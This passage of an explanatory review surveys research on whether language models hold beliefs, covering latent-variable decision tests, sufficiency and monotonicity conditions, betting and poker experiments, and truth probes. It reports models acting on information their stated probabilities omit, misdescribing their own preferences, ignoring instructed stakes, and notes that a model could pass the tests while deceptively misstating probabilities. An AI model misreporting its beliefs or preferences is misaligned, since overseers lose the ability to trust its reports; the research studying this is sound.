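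*Monotonicity* means that a higher *z* must make action more likely on every prompt, which is why *β* has to be positive. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can come out in 8,192 different patterns, and the decimal trick can encode them all. But if each decision has an exact threshold on *z*, only 14 patterns are possible, because raising *z* can only switch decisions from no to yes. (The study's equations allow for chance, so the other patterns are unlikely rather than impossible.)

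Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, showed that the two restrictions together imply a strong form of positive dependence among the observed responses, which researchers can check. If a model tended to refuse a bet on the same patients it chose to screen, one monotone number could not explain both decisions. Even positive relationships can be inconsistent with a single cause. In one of Wermuth and Marchetti's examples, the first of three measurements has a correlation of 0.6 with the second and 0.5 with the third, but the second and third have a correlation of only 0.1. If one hidden quantity had produced all three through linear effects, its correlation with the first would have to be √(0.6 × 0.5 / 0.1), or about 1.73, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1.

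Once monotonicity is assumed, conditional independence adds a substantive restriction. Suppose a model tended to bet on some patients and not on others, for reasons unrelated to kidney disease. Its bets on the same patient would then agree with one another more than *z* could explain. A general tendency to avoid bets, equal across patients, would not violate conditional independence, because *α* would absorb it.

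Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a further justification for the restrictions, based on the theory of rational choice, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs?* explains why such a theory is needed. A system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and an observer can make sense of any behaviour if free to attribute any beliefs and desires, however bizarre. To test whether a system has beliefs, we therefore need a standard for what a believer ought to do.

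### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder collected 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, including age, blood pressure history and body mass index, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a Werewolf game that other language models played and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about two conditions of a social-science survey experiment and judges which produced the higher average response. In one experiment, some participants read a news story about a rising stock market and others read one about mobile phone networks, then all rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year.

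Each model gave 16 outputs per case. One was a numerical probability, and two more were choices among five levels of likelihood. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One of these was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 posed a decision at four levels of risk in three framings:

- a threshold: act if the probability of the event is at least 1/(*r* + 1);
- a bet: win *r* points if the event occurs, and lose 1 point if it doesn't;
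- a pair of costs: a missed case costs *r* times as much as a false alarm.

The three framings are the same problem for anyone who maximises expected points or minimises expected losses. If the probability is *p*, the bet is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). The expected loss is *pr* from not acting and 1 − *p* from acting, and these are equal at that same value of *p*. Smolin and Wilder set *r* to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. In all three framings, a consistent model that gives a patient a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease should therefore act when the threshold is 5 or 10 per cent, but not when it is 20 or 33.3 per cent.

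The researchers tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Every prompt contained the whole case and an instruction to reason before answering. The researchers kept a case only if they could read all 16 of a model's outputs, so they discarded 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Discarding so many could make Llama look more coherent than it is. They discarded less than 1 per cent of cases in any domain for either GPT-5.6 model, so the same concern doesn't apply to those results.

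### How well the number predicts

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the three statements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the *concordance index* and *R²*. The concordance index takes pairs of cases with different outcomes and measures how often the predictions rank them in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *R²* measures how much smaller the squared errors are than they would be from always predicting the average.

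Suppose that in the Werewolf example *z* is 0.2 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half, and the threshold is one third. If *β* is 4, an observer who knows *z* exactly gets a concordance of 0.94 and an R² of 0.78. If *β* is 1, the scores are only 0.67 and 0.11, because the model's choices are mostly noise.

For highly capable models, the actual concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and R² was between 60 and 90 per cent. Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of acting still rose with *z*, but weakly and unevenly, whereas the strongest models' choices came close to a sharp threshold in *z*.

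Smolin and Wilder tested two more complicated descriptions. The first replaced *z* with a pair of numbers, since a model might have both a belief about the patient and a separate disposition towards, say, taking bets. The second kept one number but let its relationship with each response follow a *spline*, a curve made by joining several pieces. Both gave nearly the same predictions as the original single-number description on all 27 combinations of model and domain.

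They also looked for information about the truth that *z* had missed. If the patients a model declined to screen were mainly healthy, even among those with the same *z*, the model would be using information about their health that *z* left out. For highly capable models, this leftover information was small, averaging below 5 per cent relative to how common the outcome was. However, the researchers computed *z* for this check from all 16 responses, including the decision they were checking, so *z* may have included some information it would otherwise have missed.

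For the best models, an observer can make most of these predictions from one output, the stated probability, instead of 16. It alone recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If all the other responses together achieved a concordance of 0.90, for example, the stated probability would achieve at least 0.86. It was a noticeably poorer summary in weaker models. To learn what a strong model believes about a case, asking it for a probability works nearly as well as the full procedure.

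### Predicting decisions of a new kind

In the main test, the researchers had already seen how the model responded to the same prompts in other cases. A harder test is to predict responses to a kind of prompt that they have never used for fitting. For this they adopted a stricter equation:

logit Pr(*aⱼ* = 1) = *α* + *β*(logit *z* − logit *τⱼ*),

where *τⱼ* is the threshold that prompt *j* implies. All the prompts now share the same *α* and *β*, so the equation can't adjust to the peculiarities of each one. If *α* is 0, the model's decision threshold is exactly the one in the instructions.

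Smolin and Wilder fitted this equation to two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, then tested the equation on a new framing and a new domain together. For example, they could fit it to decisions involving thresholds and costs in medicine and Werewolf, then predict which bets the model would accept on the results of experiments. For the most capable models, the rankings were close to perfect even in this combined test, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Inferring *z* from statements of likelihood instead of decisions gave similar results, except that R² was lower when Werewolf was the unseen domain. The less capable models were much harder to predict in new settings.

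The transfer to an unfamiliar framing is the strongest result in the study. It suggests that strong models respond to the odds and stakes in much the same way however the prompt presents them. An observer could have predicted decisions about patients by learning a separate habit for each prompt, but those habits would not have helped in the new framing.

### The same decision in different words

A model can be predictable without following instructions. For example, a model told to screen every patient with at least a 33 per cent risk might screen only those whose risk it puts at 60 per cent or more. An observer who knew *z* could still predict every decision. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the thresholds in the prompts with those implied by the decisions of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, followed the instructions most closely. The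 weaker models used systematically different thresholds in different framings, and often required a higher probability to act when the action was placing a bet.

Smolin and Wilder don't insist that this is irrational, because a person who dislikes risk might also be more reluctant to bet. They suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, since their decisions in every framing vary with *z*, but may not hold them as probabilities. On this view, we can infer from a weak model's "20 per cent" that it thinks kidney disease is less likely in that patient than in one to whom it gives 40 per cent, but we can't infer which bets it will accept.

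We can't tell from the fitted thresholds whether a model's belief has changed or its caution has. Suppose that mentioning a bet halves the odds a model gives to kidney disease. It will then make the same choices as a model that keeps its belief but demands twice the odds before betting, though only the first model's belief is unstable. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separated the two by asking six small models for a new probability alongside each decision. When payoffs were added to the prompt and the evidence stayed the same, the stated probabilities moved by about 0.10 to 0.27, after allowing for sampling noise. Some apparent caution may therefore be a shift in belief, at least in small models.

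The same experiments show that coherence can depend heavily on reasoning before answering, which all of Smolin and Wilder's prompts required. When the small models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. When they reasoned first, the rate fell to between 5 and 8 per cent in three of the six models. A single number might therefore predict a model's decisions well when the model reasons first but badly when it answers directly.

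Stronger models don't always follow instructions about how to weigh outcomes either. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told four models how to weigh missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferring the decision, then estimated the weights that best explained the models' choices. The weights for GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the instructed ones more often than the other models' did, but in 12.5 per cent of settings they moved in the wrong direction. The four models were older than GPT-5.6 Terra and could also defer the decision, so the two studies aren't in direct conflict.

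*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found a much larger effect of wording. The study gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time in one version and 68.8 per cent in the other. But the outcome depended on whether enough voters chose the same way, so the wording could have changed the models' expectations about other voters as well as their willingness to take a risk. The result is therefore poor evidence about the stability of any single belief.

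*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer without extended reasoning. The models were more likely to choose a safe option when it was described by lives saved rather than lives lost. Letting them read more information first didn't reliably reduce this effect. The wording still swayed the choice in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and amount of extra information, and the gap between the two wordings shrank to within 10 percentage points in only 2. The paper cites another study that found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of framing, which fits Smolin and Wilder's results.

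### Is the number a belief?

Smolin and Wilder's models mostly formed their judgements on the spot. A model has to know in advance that kidney disease becomes more common with age, but the prompt supplies all the information about the patient, including age. The study doesn't separate the effect of the model's prior knowledge from the effect of the prompt. Its results are therefore little evidence about whether a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, stays the same across contexts. Smolin and Wilder did not infer a number from the plain question about Paris and use it to predict the model's response about the train journey.

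The prompts also made it easy to predict the model's answers and decisions from one number. All 16 concern the same yes-or-no question, and a consistent decision-maker needs only a probability to answer them, so it is not very surprising that a second number added nothing. Beliefs also normally have to be consistent with one another. Alex suspects six players, two of whom are werewolves, so the model's probabilities for the six should add up to 2. Smolin and Wilder inferred a belief about one player at a time, so they would not have noticed if the six probabilities had added up to 3.

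A more serious objection is that a model might have only a shared estimate of risk, which may not amount to a belief. A doctor's spreadsheet could calculate the risk of kidney disease from a patient's profile and compare it with any threshold. It would pass the prediction tests and follow every framing perfectly, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill. One number can also predict choices without being about any fact, like the weighted sum of priorities in Freedman and Toni's regression.

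Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They claim only that describing capable models as having beliefs helps to predict what they will do. They point out that *z* has simple relationships with very different kinds of behaviour, has properties that decision theory requires of a belief, and predicts decisions in settings where an ordinary statistical predictor would have no examples to learn from. They also argue that a description that passes these tests is more likely to be useful for evaluating or changing a model's behaviour.

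This is a good reply to the objection that the method merely summarises a model's habits on each prompt. It is a weaker reply to the spreadsheet objection, because a spreadsheet would do just as well in a new framing. Still, a probability that guides bets, votes and recommendations in the right way is most of what an economist means by a degree of belief. The spreadsheet lacks everything else we expect of a believer, such as using the estimate unprompted or revising it when someone objects. Smolin and Wilder say that future work should go beyond single decisions, and those abilities would show up there.

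The number could also reflect the case more than the model. Two competent doctors who read the same chart tend to agree, so one doctor's estimate of the risk helps predict whether the other orders a test, but that doesn't mean they share a belief state. Likewise, a strong model that worked out each answer from scratch would give consistent answers because it judged the evidence well each time. We could check this by predicting one model's decisions from another model's stated probabilities. If those predicted the decisions as well as the model's own probabilities did, *z* would mainly measure the strength of the evidence in each case. Smolin and Wilder don't report this comparison. They do find that a model's answers usually predict one another better when they follow from the same passage of reasoning, so the evidence in the case can't explain everything.

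A representationalist would want to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to *z*. Smolin and Wilder leave that open, but suggest that researchers can use a precise account of the behaviour to work out what to look for in the activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further, arguing that methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile unless they are grounded in behaviour. A search for *z* could distinguish the strong model from the two doctors. If altering one internal state changed the model's stated probability, its bets and its screening decisions together, by the amounts the equations predict, those outputs would have a common cause inside the model as well as in the patient's chart.

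## Do models act on the beliefs they state?

Smolin and Wilder could predict a strong model's decisions from the probability it stated. This doesn't show that the model acted on that probability, because something unstated could also have influenced the decision. Suppose a model states a 20 per cent chance that a patient has heart disease, then diagnoses the disease. It may have used a higher probability than it stated, or 20 per cent may be its real estimate and it may treat a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. A single choice fits both explanations, and nobody knows what preferences a language model has, if it has any.

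In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving two conditions, sufficiency and monotonicity. A model's stated probabilities must meet both if they are the beliefs behind its choices, whatever its preferences are.

### Sufficiency and monotonicity

*Sufficiency* means that once we know the model's stated probability, knowing its action doesn't help us predict the true state. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses 50 patients as ill and the other 50 as healthy. If it chose between them by chance, about 15 patients in each half will have the disease. If instead 25 of those it called ill have the disease and only 5 of the others do, the model must have used information that its stated probability left out.

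*Monotonicity* means that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. With two actions this is simple, because diagnosing illness must not become less common. But the models in this study could also defer, and a sensible model might defer rarely at 10 per cent, often at 50 per cent and rarely again at 90 per cent. The test therefore gives each action *a* a weight *dₐ* = *u*(*a*, ill) − *u*(*a*, healthy), where *u* is the value of the action to the model. If *qₐ*(*p*) is how often the model takes action *a* when it states the probability *p*, the weighted average

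Σₐ *qₐ*(*p*) *dₐ*

must never fall as *p* rises. Suppose the weights are 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "ill". A model that defers 10, 60 and 10 per cent of the time at the three probabilities, and otherwise gives the likelier diagnosis (or tosses a coin at 50 per cent), has averages of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Nobody knows the real weights, so the researchers look for any unequal weights that work. A model violates monotonicity only if none do.

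The general version of this condition, for any number of states, is *cyclic monotonicity*. For any cycle of beliefs, reassigning each belief's choice probabilities to the next belief must not increase total expected utility.

Both conditions follow from a loose definition of rationality. A near-rational agent sets its choice probabilities *q* to make expected utility, minus a cost, as high as possible:

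*q* = argmax over *λ* of { Σₐ *λₐ* Σ_θ *P*(*θ* | *x*) *u*(*a*, *θ*) − *C*(*λ*) }.

Here *x* is the case, *θ* is the true state, *P* is the agent's belief and *λ* is any candidate set of choice probabilities. The cost *C* is a strictly convex function that allows imperfect choices. With one form of *C*, the agent makes random mistakes, mostly when two actions are almost equally good. With another, it stays close to a default policy, as many fine-tuning methods encourage models to do. The utility *u* can depend only on the action and the true state. If it could also depend on other details of the case, any behaviour would count as rational, because a preference about that particular patient could explain any choice.

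In this formula, the details of a case affect the choice only through the agent's belief. Once the belief is fixed, the agent draws its action at random, so the action carries no further information about the patient. If the agent comes to think illness is more likely, actions that are worth more when the patient is ill gain expected utility, and the agent takes them more often. Every near-rational agent therefore satisfies both conditions.

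Yamin and colleagues also proved the converse. If a model's stated probabilities and choices satisfy both conditions, then some near-rational agent who really held those probabilities would produce the same data. Monotonicity guarantees that some utility and cost reproduce how often the model takes each action at each stated probability. Sufficiency guarantees that the data contain no further link between actions and illness. For this direction of the proof, the cost need only be convex, not strictly convex. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, a model that diagnosed illness more often at 50 per cent than at either 10 or 90 per cent could satisfy sufficiency, but no near-rational agent would choose that way.

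A model can pass both tests and still be dishonest. A model that always stated half the probability it used would pass, because each stated probability would still correspond to a single belief and the patients would still be in the right order. A model that stated the probability of health when asked for the probability of illness would also pass, because the tests allow any preferences, including a preference for misdiagnosing people. Checking the statements against outcomes might expose these crude distortions, but not subtler deception.

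### Four medical tasks

The researchers applied the tests to two sets of patient records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes, and to two statistical models of feverish and crying children built by a paediatric expert. They ran GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, five times each. All of these language models are now well behind the best. Each one stated its probability in one conversation and made its decision in another, so neither answer could influence the other.

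Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of task and model. To measure how badly it failed, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. If the stated probability were sufficient, adding the action wouldn't improve the predictions.

| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the action | 95 per cent interval | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
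|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5 | 2 of 4 |

The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore left out little that their actions revealed, though two of the intervals include zero improvement. The average also varied by task, from 2 per cent for fever to 16 per cent for heart disease. Sufficiency still failed after the researchers rescaled the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill, so poor calibration doesn't explain the failures.

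A model could fail in these ways without hiding anything. It might have a stable belief but state it imprecisely, saying "20 per cent" for every patient whose risk it puts between 15 and 25 per cent. Its choices could still differ between patients at the higher and lower ends of that range.

The results for monotonicity were better. Nine of the 16 combinations were strictly monotone, and six were consistent with a willingness to diagnose that sometimes stayed flat as the stated probability rose but never fell. The only clear violation was Llama on fever, and it was small. A higher stated probability usually goes with a greater willingness to diagnose, even when it doesn't reflect all the information the model has.

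A separate test checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. By the *law of iterated expectation*, a probability must equal the average of the values it could take after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each value is. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.4 chance of an abnormal heart reading, and puts the risk of disease at 0.5 if the reading is abnormal and 0.2 if it is normal. Before seeing the reading, it should put the risk at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The language models usually broke this rule by much more than simple statistical predictors trained on the same data did. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, so a model can act on its probabilities even when they are inconsistent with one another.

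### Betting against one's own forecast

If researchers give a model a goal, they can check individual choices instead of patterns across hundreds of them. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to forecast 366 real events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then to bet up to 100 dollars on them at market odds. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance should bet on it if the market odds imply 45 per cent.

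No more than 79 per cent of a model's bets matched its own forecasts in any setting, and in many settings the GPT models bet the wrong way most of the time. Yet most of the models understood the task. When the market put a fair coin's chance of heads at 25 or 75 per cent, every model except Gemma 2 9B bet on the right side. The bets were also consistent with one another, with a correlation of about 0.9 between those for two different utility functions.

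Treating the market price as new evidence could make a model's bet smaller but couldn't reverse it, because an estimate that moves partway from 60 per cent towards a price of 45 per cent is still above 45 per cent. The wording of the prompt is a more plausible explanation than the price. The coin prompt included one sample bet on each side, but the published example of the Metaculus prompt includes only a bet on "Yes", which models might have copied.

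Two other experiments found weaker inconsistencies. In one, models could look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. They generally looked answers up more often when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, the two were almost unrelated. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o mostly defended the answers it was confident about and gave up the others, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did this much less reliably.

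Better calibration barely predicted better consistency across these experiments, with an average correlation of 0.17. So a developer who makes a model's confidence more accurate can't assume that its actions will match that confidence more closely. The match may also depend on how confidence is measured. It was closest when the researchers asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the answers agreed, but they used this method only when users challenged the answers of open models, so the comparison isn't fair. Pal and colleagues accept that all their methods may fail to capture the belief a model acts on, and that a model may have no fixed confidence to capture.

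### Belief, preference or instruction?

In the betting experiments, a model could also go wrong by ignoring its assigned goal. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by letting models decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost *λ* points, and declining earned nothing. A model with confidence *c* should answer only if *c* is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50 per cent when *λ* is 1 and 99 per cent when *λ* is 100.

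The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, which is what we would want from a belief, but they also kept answering almost every question. On a very difficult set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.52 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. It would have averaged −0.17 if it had declined whenever its stated confidence was too low. Explicitly telling the models tested to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

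The points may not have influenced whether these models answered. If training has given a model a strong preference for answering, it can have exactly the confidence it states and still answer every time. Its behaviour would be consistent with sufficiency and the weak form of monotonicity, because an action that never varies carries no information and never changes in the wrong direction. This would be a failure to follow the instruction, or to adopt the preference it describes, rather than evidence of a hidden belief.

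Asking a model what it cares about isn't a reliable way to find out. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs behind four models' medical decisions from the models' choices and stated probabilities, and also had the models describe those costs. All four had difficulty describing them, and the inferred costs explained their choices much better than the described ones did.

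The model in the earlier example states a 20 per cent risk of heart disease and diagnoses it. If it does this consistently when a user has asked it to treat missed cases and false alarms as equally bad, it has failed to follow the instruction, but it could still be acting on its stated probability. If it uses 20 per cent as its threshold but says it considers both errors equally bad, it has misdescribed its preferences. If, among patients it rates at 20 per cent, it also tends to diagnose the ones who are really ill, its stated probability leaves out information that affects its choices. This analysis takes the stated probabilities as given, so a mistake in them could look like an unusual preference.

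Researchers can avoid that problem by using tasks where they know the correct probability. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a table of past cases and asked about a new one. The prompt stated the loss from each type of error, and the researchers calculated the correct probability from the table. They then split the loss from each decision into a part due to the stated belief and a remainder.

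For example, suppose a false alarm has a loss of 3, a missed case has a loss of 7, and the correct probability of illness is 0.4. The expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for diagnosing illness and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for not diagnosing it. A model that states a probability of 0.25 would not diagnose illness if it acted on that belief, because the threshold for diagnosis is 0.3. Its expected loss would then be 1.0 higher than necessary. If it diagnoses illness anyway, the remainder is −1.0 and the total is 0. The model has made the best decision, but apparently used a different probability from the one it stated.

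On the simplest tables, with no more than one feature per case, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors in its beliefs or decisions that caused losses, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. With five features, most of their losses came from inaccurate beliefs. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made poor decisions even on the simple tables. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability, between 87 and 90 per cent of its decisions were right, while with reasoning it chose reliably. So without reasoning, the model has some difficulty making the decision even when it doesn't have to work out the probability.

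The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to report accurate beliefs or to make good decisions. Rewarding only accurate beliefs didn't improve decisions to the same extent, and rewarding only good decisions barely improved the stated beliefs. If both outputs came from the same estimate, improving one should improve the other. The model seems to have learned partly separate ways of stating a probability and making a choice. Its decisions improved when its stated belief was still in the context, so writing a probability down may connect the two.

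An action can also follow from a belief that is badly wrong. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models play a version of chess in which a player wins by capturing a secretly chosen piece. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it considered more than 50 per cent likely to be the secret one, and was right once. Capturing a piece makes sense if you think it will win the game, so these results show bad beliefs rather than a failure to act on them. Captures are an especially hard test of the model's beliefs because the opponent tends to leave unimportant pieces exposed. Joshi warns that the study was small and mostly of one model.

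### Games with hidden information

In games of this kind, a player can do badly by misjudging the opponent, or by judging the opponent correctly and then playing badly. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. They asked each model what it believed the opponent was hiding and compared the answers with the correct beliefs about an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy.

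On average, a model would have had to shift 25 to 29 percentage points of probability to reach the correct beliefs. A player who learned nothing from the opponent's moves would have been closer. The models' actions only weakly followed even these poor beliefs. Where a model's actions varied enough for a fair test, Qwen2.5 chose a best response to its stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral Nemo 17 points more often, and OLMo 2 slightly less often than chance. The comparison with chance matters because a random move in the simplest poker game is a best response half the time.

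However, the prompt for beliefs described an opponent who couldn't be exploited, while the prompt for actions didn't describe the opponent. A model might have had one belief about a perfect opponent and another about the one it was playing. Kingston and colleagues therefore claim only that the two outputs are inconsistent.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether the activations of three larger open models encoded more accurate beliefs than the models stated. In four of five comparisons, linear probes on the activations predicted the hidden facts more accurately than the models' own statements did. In about 95 per cent of simple two-action games, the best response to the probed belief would have earned a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B's play was only about a third of the way from random to the best possible.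 The models were no better at using their stated beliefs than their probed ones.

This is good evidence that the models play badly, but weaker evidence that they fail to use a belief. In the researchers' sample prompt, one action has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, yet the player chose the other in rounds 2 and 8, a mistake it could have avoided without any belief about the opponent. If the player's four payoffs are drawn independently, half of all two-action games have one action that is always better. The models also had to reply with only the letter of their action, so they could not reason in writing. A probe trained on the true answers can also find information that the model never uses as a belief. A simple predictor given only the moves identified the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did.

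Sobotka and colleagues also tried to change the models' beliefs by steering their activations. In the two-action games, this shifted the models' play in the direction implied by the new belief about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed their play much more, but the models didn't reliably earn more points.

### The belief-action gap

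*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) separates the regret from ignoring a belief from the regret due to uncertainty. Suppose an agent thinks a prize worth 1 point is behind the left door with probability 0.6 and behind the right door with probability 0.4, but chooses the right door. Its expected score is 0.4, whereas an agent that knew where the prize was would score 1, so its total regret is 0.6. Choosing the left door would have raised its expected score to 0.6, so 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the regret comes from not acting on its belief. This part is the *belief-action gap*. The other 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 is the value of knowing the true state, which the agent would have lacked even if it had chosen the left door. Both parts are calculated using only the agent's own belief about where the prize is, so an agent that is confident the prize is behind the wrong door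 and opens that door has almost no gap.

The researchers measured the gap in gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate the model's belief about its position, the key and the door, and inferred the value of each state from its moves. They did this both before and after the model reasoned about a move.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
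|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less certain. This suggests that reasoning helps the model use information it already has, rather than giving it a clearer picture of the grid. But the measurements are rough. In positions not used to train the probes, they found the exact location 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13 per cent afterwards, so the increase in uncertainty may be partly due to worse probes. The size of the original gap between beliefs and moves is also wrong if the values inferred before reasoning are wrong. Those values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves, when guessing among four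 directions would get 25 per cent.

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The preference typically settled about halfway through. Before that it changed often, but these changes were rarely connected to correcting a mistake about the grid. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with any of the model's six answers about its current situation becoming right or wrong.

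Changing the text of the reasoning had a large effect on the model's move. When the researchers gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move from that decision and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one it had originally made. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct always changed its preferred move when the probability it gave to the move it would eventually make was below 0.7, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

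Editing the activations had much less effect. Steering them towards a chosen move succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. The relevant information may be elsewhere in the model, or in a form that these edits don't reach, so their failure doesn't show that the model's internal beliefs have no effect on its moves.

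The edits to the text don't show that the model uses its stated beliefs either. The model can follow a sentence that recommends a move as an instruction, without changing what it believes about the grid. A better test would change one belief, such as whether the door is locked, and check whether the model then chooses the move that would make sense if that belief were true.

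## Can beliefs be read from a model's activations?

To change one belief inside a model, such as whether a door is locked, a researcher must first find it, usually with a probe. A probe receives the model's activations but not the text, so any information it extracts about a statement must come from what the model has computed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to neuroscience, where classifiers use brain scans to decode what a person is representing. But each point in a brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can record every number in a model.

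### Building a truth probe

A truth probe is trained on statements that people have labelled true or false. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each one through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the full stop, where attention can have brought in information from the whole sentence. This gave 32 vectors per statement, one for each layer, with 4,096 numbers in each vector. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70 per cent of the statements and tested it on the rest.

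Each probe was a logistic regression:

Pr(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *h* is the activation vector for one statement and *μ* is the average activation vector over the training statements. Training adjusts the vector *w*, called the *truth direction*, until the outputs match the labels as well as possible.

A simpler method skips the training and sets *w* to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. If activations had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (4, 2) and false ones (2, 1), the truth direction *w* would be (2, 1) and the midpoint between the averages would be (3, 1.5). A new statement at (4, 1) would differ from the midpoint by (1, −0.5), so its score would be 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. Because the score is positive, the probe would classify the statement as true.

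If the second number varies a lot for reasons unrelated to truth, logistic regression can learn to give it less weight, which a difference of means can't do. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* and chose logistic regression because its probes worked better on kinds of statement the probes had not been trained on.

The function σ turns a score of 1.5 into 0.82, but this number is not the model's degree of belief. Doubling *w* would raise it to 0.95 without changing any classification. Training sets the size of *w* to reduce the probe's errors, without regard to how confident the model is.

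A probe that does well on new sentences about cities may only have learned something about cities. To test whether probes generalize across subjects, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, chemical elements and inventions. They trained small neural networks on the activations of Meta's OPT 6.7B for statements on five subjects, then tested them on the sixth. These probes were good at classifying statements on the unseen subject as true or false, so the model seemed to represent truth in a way that didn't depend on the subject.

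### A probe that needs no labels

Labels limit a probe to what people already know. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without them in a method called *Contrast-Consistent Search*. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and looks for a probe whose outputs behave like the probabilities of two opposites. If *p*⁺ is the output for the statement and *p*⁻ the output for its negation, the loss for the pair is

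(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the outputs add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, without which a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every input.

| Output for the statement | Output for its negation | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
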